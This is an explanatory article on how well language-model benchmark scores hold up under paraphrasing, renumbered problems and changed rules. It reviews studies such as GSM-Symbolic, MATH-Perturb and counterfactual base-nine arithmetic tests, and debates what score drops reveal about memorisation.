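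Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3 per cent on the original SimpleQA questions and 38.4 per cent when the researchers took its most common result across the paraphrases. But it did not get all the same questions right. About 45 of its 1,040 answers went from right to wrong (about 11 per cent of its right answers), and about 45 others became right (about 7 per cent of the rest), so the changes cancelled out.

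GPT-4.1 got 49.2 per cent of SimpleQA questions right in at least one wording but only 25.0 per cent right in every wording. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 85.7 and 58.5 per cent. Faghih and colleagues infer that models often have knowledge that they fail to retrieve under some wordings.

Some of the instability has less to do with knowledge. On the factual tests, the researchers labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9 per cent on TruthfulQA by either method, but its label changed on 23.1 per cent of the questions. Its flip rates imply that only about half of these changes involved a correct answer. In the rest, the model switched between answering wrongly and declining to answer.

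Messing pointed out that switching off the randomness also hides a model's uncertainty. If the model was almost evenly split between a right and a wrong answer, a paraphrase that shifts the balance slightly will take it from always right to always wrong. With one completion per wording, the researchers couldn't distinguish a model confused by the wording from one that had been close to guessing all along.

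In one experiment to recover the hidden knowledge, seven models paraphrased each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six gave more right answers, but most also became much more willing to answer. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent, which looks more like extra guessing than better retrieval.

In mathematics, faulty paraphrases explain part of the loss. Nearly every model, strong or weak, lost between four and six points on GSM8K. People who checked a sample disagreed with the automatic filter on about 8 per cent of the GSM8K pairs, and if a paraphrase changes the problem, even a perfect model will miss the original answer. When the researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-5 as a second judge of meaning, the share of questions on which GPT-4.1-mini's usual result differed from its original one fell from 2.7 to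 1.4 per cent, while GPT-3.5's stayed at about 12.7. So faulty paraphrases accounted for about half of GPT-4.1-mini's small instability, but almost none of GPT-3.5's.

Larger models were also more consistent. Within the Qwen 3 series, the same measure on GSM8K fell from 17.7 per cent for the smallest model to 4.1 per cent for the largest, and to 3.1 per cent when the largest reasoned at length before answering.

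### Do rankings survive?

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, using the original wording of each question and five paraphrases written by GPT-4o mini. On average, a model's answer changed across the six wordings for 15 to 30 per cent of the questions. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved. The researchers had not yet checked the paraphrases by hand, so some of the decline may be due to paraphrases that changed a question's meaning.

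The order of the models hardly changed. Lunardi's team measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap. It was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95 per cent of pairs kept their order. However, the models' average accuracy ranged from 24 to 87 per cent, and no paraphrase will lift the worst of them above the best. A buyer usually compares models that are a point or two apart. Romanou and colleagues found that small changes which preserve meaning can alter rankings substantially, and the two studies may disagree because of how close the models were.

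Lunardi and colleagues also found that among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, while among larger models consistency and accuracy rose together. They couldn't fully explain why the most consistent small models were so often wrong. One possible explanation is that some models always chose the same option number, which would make them perfectly consistent however a question was worded. Six models have almost identical scores on every benchmark, all between 22 and 27 per cent, as one would expect if each of them did this.

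### Requests that agents leave unfinished

Wording can also affect whether an AI agent does what its user wants. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests to email assistants in different styles and in the grammar of four varieties of English. An indirect version of "Forward Dana's invoice to accounts" might be "Accounts still don't seem to have Dana's invoice". The table gives the success rate of their main model, GPT-5.6 Terra, on three benchmarks, and the change in percentage points when requests were indirect or formal.

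| Benchmark | Original request | Indirect | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnronQA: questions about an email archive | 92.8 | −3.2 | −1.0 |
| ToolTalk: conversations that require software tools | 52.7 | −22.4 | −13.9 |
| WorkBench: office email tasks | 90.7 | −10.7 | −12.2 |

All of these changes except the −1.0 are too large to put down to chance. Indirect requests also had the most general effect. Two other models did worse with them on both comparison benchmarks, although one of the four declines could have been chance.

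When requests were reworded, the agents mostly erred by omitting actions. On ToolTalk, the share of required actions that the agent carried out fell by 11.3 percentage points when requests were indirect, with no clear change in the rate of incorrect actions. On WorkBench, formal requests raised the share of tasks in which the agent took no action from 0.4 to 12.2 per cent. The rate of unwanted changes to the mailbox fell from 8.9 to 4.8 per cent.

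A hint may not count as a paraphrase of an instruction. The remark about Dana's invoice could be a request or a complaint, and an agent may be sensible to wait for a clearer instruction before sending someone's mail. Chen and colleagues used an AI judge to confirm that each rewrite asked for the same thing, and two of the researchers agreed with each other completely about intent on a sample of 120. Even so, only 64 of the 90 WorkBench tasks had an indirect version that passed their checks. Caution is a less convincing explanation for failures on the formal requests, which usually kept the original verb but often moved it into a subordinate clause.

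Rewriting can also lower scores by itself. Shortening the requests on ToolTalk lowered the score by 9 points, though the researchers had expected it to make no difference. Formal and indirect rewrites caused larger drops, but part of those drops may come from departing from the benchmark's original text in any way.

On EnronQA, errors sometimes came from the search tool rather than the language model. With a tool that matches keywords, wordy requests lowered accuracy by 26 points because the extra words pushed the relevant email out of the top five results. With a better search tool, accuracy fell by only 3 points. An evaluator who saw only the first result might have blamed the language model.

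### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

In an early study from 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that trivial changes in a prompt's formatting could move a model's accuracy by as much as 76 points, as Faghih and colleagues recount. Swings that large may reflect something other than a change in the model's ability.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the reported sensitivity to scoring, particularly rigid answer matching. Suppose the scoring software looks for "The answer is 31". If a reworded prompt leads the model to write "Mia has 31 pens left", the software marks the answer wrong. The score falls even though the model solved the problem both times, and the evaluator reports that the model is sensitive to wording.

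Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness when the model doesn't write an answer. In a common method, the evaluator computes the probability that the model assigns to the text of each option and takes the most probable option as the model's answer. This favours familiar phrasing, so a model that can correctly describe how minerals leave a coloured streak when rubbed on a tile may still assign a low probability to an option that describes the test in an unusual way.

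In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Meta by training small models from scratch. They trained one model on English documents and another on the same documents translated into Spanish and back, so the two should have nearly the same knowledge. Under standard scoring, the model trained on the original text led by 2.3 points on ARC-Easy, a school science test, and by 4.4 points on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how a passage continues.

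Their remedy, ParaEval, gives every option up to six wordings and scores it by the best one:

score(option i) = the highest value of log P(wording j of option i | question), over all its wordings j

The lead shrank to 0.1 points on ARC-Easy, and the other model moved ahead by 1.3 points on HellaSwag. ParaEval also narrowed most of the gaps between English and Spanish models. In a separate check on ARC-Easy, the English model led the Spanish one by 5.3 points under standard scoring, but the two scored 33.1 and 33.2 per cent when they had to write out their answers.

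In another experiment, the researchers reworded only the correct answer, using the wording to which the model assigned the highest probability, and accuracy on the ARC science tests rose by 8 to 14 points. Accuracy was bound to rise, because only the correct answer had several chances to score well. The comparison between matched models is better evidence, because ParaEval gives all the options the same advantage.

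ParaEval rewords only the answers. It therefore shows that one way of scoring is sensitive to phrasing, but doesn't measure how models respond when a user rephrases a question. Lunardi's team partly avoided this problem because their models chose options by number. But they read only the most probable token and allowed no reasoning in their main test, so their results may not carry over to models that reason before they answer.

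Rigid answer matching can't explain the results of Faghih and colleagues. The models they tested wrote free-form answers to the factual questions, and the researchers accepted a label only if at least three of four AI judges agreed on it. For mathematics, they treated equivalent forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. Many results still changed with the wording. The judges may have been inconsistent about borderline factual answers, but there is little room for inconsistent grading in arithmetic, and the weaker models were still unstable there.

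Grading errors are even less likely to explain the failures in *Humanity's First Exam*. Kelly and colleagues told an AI grader to accept equivalent answers, and a second model judged only 3 per cent of the answers marked wrong to be possibly right. GPT-6.2 Astra gave about 73 wrong answers in 3,264 completions. If the 3 per cent applies to it too, about two of those answers were possibly right, which could account for at most two of the ten or so families that it lost.

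The email agents are the clearest case, because WorkBench compares the final state of the mailbox and other records with the state the task required, rather than grading text. This can be too strict, since one wrong detail in a message counts as failure. But when formal wording leads an agent to take no action on 12 per cent of its tasks, a more lenient grader would still mark those tasks as failures.

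## Does a drop on renumbered problems show memorisation?

A model that still answers 31 when the pens problem is renumbered has probably memorised the original answer. But evaluators usually see only a lower score, which can have several causes.

A model can also memorise a method, such as "multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third". The table shows which changes to a problem still let the model use each kind of memory.

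| Change to the problem | Is a memorised answer still right? | Does a memorised method still work? |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | Yes | Usually |
| New language | Yes, if the model recognises the problem | Usually |
| New story, same numbers | Yes, if the model recognises the problem | Usually |
| New numbers, same method | No | Yes |
| Small change that defeats the method | No | No |

A model that succeeds on many renumbered problems must be doing more than recalling answers. Inferring memorisation from a drop is much less secure, and researchers have argued about that inference since 2024.

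### The GSM-Symbolic experiment

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, into templates with slots for names and numbers. They gave every slot a range of values and added conditions, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. They then generated 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models on all 5,000. The table gives the percentage of right answers for seven of the models. The last column is for a separate test that also added an irrelevant clause.

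| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 10.1 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on the new versions, though GPT-4o's loss was negligible. Changing only the names moved scores less than changing the numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the models' training data. They also concluded more broadly that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce solution steps from their training data.

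Even if leaked questions caused the whole drop, that would not show that the model's whole score came from memorisation. Suppose a model can work out 80 per cent of such problems and has memorised the answers to half of the rest. It will score 90 per cent on the originals and 80 per cent on the renumbered versions. The 10-point drop measures what memorisation added to the score, and the 80 per cent is the better estimate of what the model can do.

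### Could the drop be chance?

Each model answered each original question only once, so its original score is based on 100 answers. A score of 88 per cent on 100 questions has a margin of error of about ±6 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's score fell by 5.9 points.

The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* applied a standard significance test to the published scores. Three models did significantly worse on the new versions of the problems, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no clear change. Two of the four significant results, those for base Gemma-7B and base Llama-3-8B, are doubtful because they depend on scores that look like copying errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same score on the new versions, 25.6, for the base and instruction-tuned Gemma-7B, although the two got 50 and 33 of the originals right. The base and instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B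 also share a score.

The post found some evidence of a general decline. Many of the 25 models are close relatives, so the post also compared groups of seven less closely related models. If renumbering made no difference, a result at least as lopsided would arise about 5 or 8 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also found it striking that a model's score varied so much between sets of 100 new questions, by more than 12 points for Gemma-2-9B. But a model with an independent 0.8 probability of getting each question right would show a gap of about 18 points between its best and worst scores on 50 such sets. The observed spread is smaller, probably because models nearly always get some templates right and nearly always get others wrong.

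In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that these tests are based on a wrong view of reasoning. They argue that someone who truly understands a school problem will get it right every time, whatever the names, so there should be almost no random variation. They accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions. Their standard is a reasonable ideal, but a model can fall short of it by making occasional slips, as people do. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that people would rarely slip on such simple sums, but they did not test any people.

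Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open models and used a mixed model to compare each renumbered problem with its original, which the published averages did not allow. Only eight models showed a significant change. If renumbering had no effect on any model, about one of the 20 would still show a significant change by chance, so some of the eight changes are probably real. Renumbering may also have affected the other 12, because with only 100 original answers per model, the test would often miss a real drop of a few points.

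### Larger numbers test arithmetic too

To solve a word problem, a model has to find the right steps and then calculate correctly. Its chance of success is roughly

P(right answer) = P(right method) × P(right arithmetic, given the method)

Suppose a model finds the right method for 95 per cent of problems and then calculates correctly 99 per cent of the time. It will score about 94 per cent. If the renumbered problems use larger numbers and its calculation accuracy falls to 90 per cent, its score will fall to about 86 per cent, even though it finds the method just as often and has memorised nothing.

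The Apple templates made some numbers larger. One was based on a problem about 62 toys but generated problems with between 100 and 500, so it could never have produced the original. The ICLR Blogposts analysis measured how well two models add numbers of different lengths and used the results to predict how often each would get all three of this template's sums right. For Phi-3.5-mini, it predicted 86.6 per cent with numbers like those in the original and 82.1 per cent with the template's. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the predicted difference was only 0.8 points.

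This was a single template, but Długosz and colleagues found the same tendency across the whole set. At the point where the two sets differ most, the share of numbers below a given size is 12 percentage points lower in the new problems than in the originals. To measure the effect on accuracy, they gave each question a score for the size of its numbers:

γ = the sum of log₁₀(n) over every whole number n written in digits in the question

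The original pens problem contains 12, 3 and 5, so γ is about 2.3. The renumbered version, with 14, 4 and 9, has a γ of 2.7. Changing the original numbers to 120, 30 and 50 would raise γ to 5.3, because each extra digit adds 1. The measure does not account for fractions, decimals or carrying in sums.

When Długosz and colleagues allowed for γ, the effect of renumbering was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Four of the original 20 models therefore still show a significant change that larger numbers do not explain.

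Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that arithmetic errors did not explain the drop. They checked the equations in Gemma-2-9B-it's answers and found that 98.9 per cent were correct on the original benchmark and 98.3 per cent on the new versions. The effect on the score can be larger than this difference, because a problem can require several calculations. If each problem required four, and any error made the answer wrong, the score would fall by about 2.3 points. It fell by 7.9, so arithmetic is probably only a small part of the explanation, at least for this model.

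An evaluator could separate the two explanations by making some of the new numbers easier. For example, Mia could buy two boxes of ten pens and give away five, which keeps the method the same but simplifies the arithmetic. A model that had memorised the original answer should still do worse on such versions, while one that struggles with large numbers should do better.

Długosz and colleagues say that arithmetic errors should not count as failures of reasoning. That is reasonable if the claim is that a model finds the right method. But if the claim is that it answers word problems correctly, an arithmetic error is a failure like any other, and the evaluator needs to state how large the numbers in the problems may be.

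### Different models, different weaknesses

Mirzadeh and colleagues showed the models eight solved problems before each question. Długosz and colleagues rewrote those solutions in four other formats, two in ordinary language and two as computer code, and tested the eight affected models again. In the code formats, the model writes a short program and a computer does the calculation. Długosz and colleagues suggested explanations for five of the eight models.

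| Model | When the effect of renumbering appeared | Suggested weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | With reworded solutions, but not when the solutions first listed the given quantities | Keeping track of which number belongs to which thing |
| Phi-2 | With both ordinary-language formats, but not with code | Arithmetic |
| Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B | Only with the original format, and with little sign of trouble with large numbers | Reliance on patterns learned in training |
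| Llama-3-8B | Only with the original format, but accuracy fell sharply in ordinary-language formats and many answers were empty | Following an unfamiliar format while solving the problem |

They present these as hypotheses, and there is little evidence for each. An effect may be significant in one format but not in another even though its size differs very little between the two. For example, Phi-3.5-mini still showed a significant effect in one code format, but its p-value of 0.0495 was just below the 0.05 threshold. Testing eight models in four formats gave 32 chances for such a result.

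The re-analysis undermines the claim that the drop was general, but it does not rule out memorisation. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than learned patterns for the drops in Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral. They left out OpenAI's models, tested no model with more than 30 billion parameters, and did not rerun the test with the irrelevant clause, where the drops were much larger.

### The irrelevant clause

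One of Apple's examples asks how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days and mentions that five of Sunday's were a bit smaller than average. Their size does not affect the total of 190, but o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. Solved examples of the same question without the extra clause did not restore the accuracy of models that had done well on the ordinary versions. The drop in accuracy is far too large to be chance, and the ICLR Blogposts analysis found it significant for all 25 models.

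Since the clause leaves the answer unchanged, a model that recalled the answer would have been right. The errors are better evidence of a crude rule, such as subtracting any number that comes with a word like "smaller". Some of the clauses might also mislead a careful reader. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them, and the "if" suggests that the donation matters.

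*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, tested how much ambiguity contributes to the drop. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses, which yielded 945 usable questions. GPT-5.5 judged the added clause truly irrelevant in 117 of them. On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as models had in the original experiment. On the 117 questions, they lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

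This is good evidence that these three models can ignore a clause when it is plainly irrelevant, but weaker evidence of why models failed in 2024. Some of the rejected clauses would change the correct answer, such as one saying that three of a player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three. Apple's clauses may have been better, and a similar drop on both sets does not show that the causes were the same. Ambiguity also can't explain every published error. When a problem gave today's prices and mentioned that prices had been 10 per cent lower last year, o1-preview took 10 per cent off the current bill.

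The audit may also have selected easy cases, since a clause that one strong model identifies as irrelevant probably won't lead another to a wrong answer. GPT-5.5 kept 12 per cent of the clauses and a second AI auditor kept 36 per cent, but the losses were indistinguishable from zero under either one. A score of 95 per cent on 117 questions has a margin of error of about ±4 points, so the test rules out a 30-point loss but not a small one.

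### Do newer models still lose points?

*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 more recent model settings, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with at least five completions per question. The models scored an average of 2.4 points lower on Apple's renumbered problems than on GSM8K. The losses ranged from 0.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 5.2 for GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort. The average loss on paraphrases was 1.2 points.

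All 14 models scored lower on the renumbered problems, but they all answered the same questions, so the drops are not 14 independent pieces of evidence. Slightly harder numbers or a few faulty answer keys would lower all the scores together. The strongest models in late 2026 are considerably more capable than the ones tested.

Singh and colleagues' own variants keep the numbers and the answer but change the story. For example, a plague that infects people might become a rumour that spreads. Changing the story lowered the models' scores by an average of 4.0 points on the original problems and 8.3 points on Apple's renumbered ones.

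The size of these losses depends partly on how Singh and colleagues selected the variants. They had three reference models attempt each variant and dropped many of those on which all three agreed, partly because these might be too easy. On the hardest filter setting, which drops every variant the three agreed on, the average loss on the new-story versions of already altered problems reached about 28 per cent. Because the loss grows with the strictness of the filter, it can't be read as a measure of how much models had memorised.

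Some new stories also require an extra step or change the problem. In one published example, Arjun takes $1,100 to a shop, buys four packs of crackers at 25 cents each, spends the rest on pretzels at $1 each, and has $11 left, so he buys 1,088 packs of pretzels. In the parallel version, Priya "spent $1100" on baskets at the same prices and has 1 per cent of her money left. Singh and colleagues evidently mean that she began with $1,100, which again gives 1,088. But a model that took the wording literally would assume she spent the full $1,100, answer 1,099, and get no credit.

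Their clearest evidence of memorisation came from faulty variants. While checking the questions, they found some whose numbers had been changed by mistake, making the original answer wrong. Models sometimes gave the original answer anyway, which is much stronger evidence than a lower average score.

### Comparing questions that models may have trained on

In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of American school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students made two versions of each problem. The original method still solved one version, which usually had new numbers. The other version looked almost as similar to the original, but the original method no longer worked. The answer changed in both.

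MATH has a training set, which developers are free to use, and a test set, which they are not supposed to train on. Huang and colleagues edited problems from both, and comparing the two drops in score is a better test for memorisation than looking at a single drop. Scores should fall by similar amounts in both sets if the edits made the problems slightly harder, but by more in the training set if models had memorised its problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 18 models, on the original problems and on the edited versions that keep the same solution method.

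| Model | Training set: original | Training set: same method | Test set: original | Test set: same method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 35.4 | 24.3 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8 | 57.3 | 67.0 | 60.0 |
| o1-mini | 93.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 97.4 |

MetaMath-13B's results are hard to explain without memorisation. When the numbers were changed, it lost 25 points on the training problems and none on the test problems. It also did no better on edited training problems than on test problems, so what it learned from the originals did not carry over to new numbers. Llama-3.1-8B shows a milder version of this pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about as much on the test problems as on the training problems, so its drop is not evidence that it had memorised the training set in particular. The samples are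 small, with 164 training problems and 115 test problems, and the comparison would miss memorisation if the test problems had also leaked into the models' training data.

### When the method no longer works

Every model did worse on the versions where the original method fails. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3 per cent on all the original problems, 95.0 on the versions that keep the method, and 78.5 on the versions where it fails. GPT-4o's scores, in the same order, were 67.0, 62.0 and 39.4. The drop alone does not show that the models were applying a memorised method, because Huang and colleagues deliberately made these last versions harder and give no human scores for comparison.

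The wrong answers are more informative. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table are in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The altered problem picks the three in order and asks for the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second person must now be in the middle, which happens in a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12.

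That was one completion. When the researchers ran the prompt 20 more times, the model was right half the time, and only about three of its ten errors were of this kind. The model sometimes fell back on the familiar problem, so a single completion could have made this tendency look either absent or decisive.

Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40 per cent) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25 per cent) to memorised methods or assumptions. The percentages are rough because the samples are small. For most models, fewer than a tenth of all errors on these versions matched the original answer, so simple recall of answers was rare. A test that looked only for original answers would have missed most of the memorisation.

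In another experiment, the researchers put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, so that the old method was available to the model. Nearly all the models improved on the versions that the method could solve. On the versions that needed a different method, the solution helped with some problems but misled the models on some they had previously solved, and the net gain was under five points for most models. A model can therefore misapply a method it has just read in the prompt, even if it did not memorise that method in training.

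### Training on reworded test questions

Paraphrases are a particularly poor check for memorisation if the training data already contains reworded test questions. A search for exact copies will miss these rewordings, but training on them may still raise the model's score on the original test. It may also raise the score on the evaluator's paraphrases, because they resemble the rewordings. Consistent success across paraphrases could then be mistaken for robust ability.

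Changing the numbers exposes this kind of memorised answer, but many tests contain few numbers. For a factual science question, the evaluator may need to change a condition so that a different answer is correct, or write a new question on the same point. Published variants can also leak into training data, so Singh and colleagues designed their method to generate new ones for each evaluation.

Looking for traces of memorisation in the model itself is not yet a good substitute. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, deliberately overtrained three small models on 200 problems for 10 or 20 passes, then tried to distinguish those problems from 200 others the models had not trained on. Their most stable test measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answers. Given one problem from each set, it would pick out the training problem between 51 and 65 per cent of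 the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For one model, the rate was already about 65 per cent before the overtraining, so even that figure may reflect little memorisation. If such tests barely detect overtraining, a negative result for an ordinary model is only weak evidence that it has not memorised the problems.

### New solutions or cheaper ones?

Li and colleagues used variants mainly to study what training adds. A model that solves a problem more often after training may have gained a new ability, or it may already have been able to find the solution on rare occasions and now finds it more reliably. Telling these apart requires many completions per problem. If the untrained model catches up with the trained one when both get hundreds of attempts, training mostly reduced the number of attempts needed, but if it is still behind, training probably widened the range of problems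 the model can solve.

The researchers took 100 competition problems, 40 from the AMC contest and 60 from the harder AIME. For each problem they made three paraphrases, three renumbered versions and five translations. They collected 48 completions of the original and 16 of each variant, which makes 224 per problem, and counted a problem as solved if any of the 224 was right. They compared base models, which have had only their initial training on large amounts of text, with versions trained further in mathematics.

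On AMC, the base versions of two Qwen3 models solved 98 to 100 per cent of the problems within 224 attempts, so further training could only make success more frequent. On AIME, the base versions of the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models solved 47 and 55 per cent. Training them on worked solutions from a stronger model raised these figures to 77 and 83 per cent. The versions that Qwen itself released solved 90 per cent at both sizes.

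This is evidence that training can expand the range of problems a model can solve, at least within 224 attempts. A base model that finds a solution once in a thousand attempts has a 20 per cent chance of finding it in 224, so some apparently new solutions may be ones the base model could already find, but very rarely. Lucky guesses can make the effect of training look smaller, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a base model that produces many different answers will sometimes hit the right one.

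The training method also mattered. The released DeepSeek-Math model, which had gone through reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers), did better on a single attempt than the researchers' own version, which was trained on worked solutions. But with hundreds of attempts, it solved no more problems than their version.

The pooled score does not rule out memorised answers. Only the renumbered versions change the answer, so a model could succeed on 176 of the 224 attempts by remembering the original one, and a single success is enough for a problem to count as solved. The dates of the problems are some evidence against memorisation, because half of the 60 AIME problems are from 2026, after Qwen released its models. Those models failed at most six of the 60, so they solved at least 24 of the 30 that they could not have seen.

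A stricter measure is whether the model solves every variant of a problem, with 16 attempts at each. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the share of problems solved in all three paraphrases rose from 26 per cent in the base version to 58 per cent after training on worked solutions, and was 84 per cent in the released version. Li and colleagues report the same pattern for the renumbered problems, where recalling the original answer would not have helped.

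## What do tests under changed rules show?

A model that has memorised how to add in base ten can pass any number of sums that differ only in their numbers. To find out whether it could add under other conditions, an evaluator needs a changed-rule variant, such as a sum in base nine, where the model still adds each column but carries at nine instead of ten.

### Eleven tasks with one rule changed

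Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built eleven tests of this kind. They treat a task as a function

y = f_w(x)

where x is the input, y is the right output and w is the set of conditions, or "world", in which the task takes place. If x is 27 + 34 and w is the number base, then y is 61 in base ten, 62 in base nine and 63 in base eight. Most benchmarks vary x and leave w alone. Wu and colleagues varied w, expecting a model with a general grasp of the task to do about equally well in each world.

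The table gives percentage scores for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning in every task except writing programs. A range means the researchers tried several changes.

| Task | What changes | Usual rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | The number base | 98.2 | 38.6 to 74.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
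| Writing programs | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | Word order | 76.0 | 66.0 to 70.0 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |
| Locating objects in a room | Compass directions | 98.0 | 9.0 to 71.0 |
| Drawing objects with code | Objects are rotated or upside down | 86.0 | 47.0 to 52.0 |
| Placing guitar chords | The tuning of the strings | 42.5 | 10.0 to 25.8 |
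| Recalling notes of a melody | The key | 64.3 | 44.9 |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 |
| Playing the card game SET | The rule for one attribute | 100 | 61.0 |

These scores are out of date, since GPT-4 is far behind current models. Most scores were above chance, from which Wu and colleagues concluded that the models of the time had some general skill. They also concluded that the models relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

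In the arithmetic task, GPT-4's best result outside base ten was in base sixteen (74.0 per cent) and its worst was in base nine (38.6 per cent), although nine is much closer to ten. Bases eight and sixteen are common in computing, so they probably appear more often in training data than base nine. A general procedure for carrying would work equally well in rare and common bases. Wu and colleagues interpret the difference as a memorisation-like effect.

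However, worked examples removed much of the loss. One example raised GPT-4's score on base-eight addition from 60.2 to 97.3 per cent. Sixteen examples raised its base-nine score to 88.4 per cent, still 11.5 points below base ten.

The result is starker in chess, where GPT-4 was given 400 generated four-move openings, half of them legal, and had to judge whether each was legal. With the knights and bishops swapped, it scored 53.6 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the margin of error is about ±5 points, so there is no clear sign that the model could do the altered task at all.

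### Did the model understand the new rule?

A model may fail in base nine because it overlooked the instruction and worked in base ten. Wu and colleagues therefore added a *counterfactual comprehension check*, a much easier question whose answer also depends on the new rule. For arithmetic, they asked which number follows a given one. The number after 18 is 20 in base nine, but a model still working in base ten would answer 19. For code, they asked for the value of expressions such as "qrstu"[4], which is "t" if counting starts at one and "u" if it starts at zero.

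GPT-4 passed 90 per cent of the checks in base nine, but a model that ignored the instruction to use base nine would score 50 per cent. This is because half of the 200 questions used numbers ending in 0, and the number after 40 is 41 in any of these bases. If all of GPT-4's errors were on the other half, it got 80 per cent of the questions that tested whether it used base nine right.

The same reasoning applies to the weaker models, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2. They scored 47.5 and 53.5 per cent on the base-nine check, about what they would have scored by ignoring the base. Their base-nine addition scores, both below 1 per cent, are therefore weak evidence of whether they could have added in base nine had they followed the instruction. Wu and colleagues accept that a low check score makes the result harder to interpret, but they think gaps this large still suggest a skill tied to base ten.

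The check is more useful in chess. GPT-4 named the new starting squares correctly every time, yet judged openings no better than chance. It had understood the new layout but failed to apply it. Passing a check in a separate query doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the rule throughout a longer problem.

### When a new rule leaves the answer alone

The original pens problem, with 12 pens in a box, is useless as a base-eight variant. Its answer is written 31 in both bases, so a model that ignored the new rule would still be right.

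With 15 pens in a box, the variant works. The base-ten answer is 15 × 3 − 5 = 40. In base eight, 15 means thirteen, three boxes hold thirty-nine, and thirty-four remain. That is four eights and two, or 42. The wrong answers are informative too:

| What the model does | Its answer |
|---|---|
| Works in base eight throughout | 42 |
| Ignores the rule | 40 |
| Reads the question in base eight but answers in base ten | 34 |
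| Works in base ten and converts only the answer | 50 |

Checking that the calculation involves a carry isn't enough, because the final answer can still be the same in both bases. For example, 13 × 3 is 39 in base ten and 41 in base eight, but subtracting 5 from each gives 34 in both.

Wu and colleagues kept only sums whose final answer in the new base differed from the base-ten answer. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a similar filter to a base-nine dataset, discarding problems for which decimal arithmetic would give an accepted answer. In bases eight and nine, this filtering leaves only sums with a carry, whereas about a quarter of two-digit sums in base ten need none, so the unfamiliar sums are slightly harder on average. That difference in difficulty can't explain GPT-4's drop in accuracy, because GPT-4 got nearly all the base-ten sums right, including those with carries.

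### Number bases and newer models

Later models have done much better on some tests of number bases. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in an experiment that varied the base. But in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), two small models trained by reinforcement learning became much less accurate when problems set out rules that contradicted known facts. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent and the smaller's from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent.

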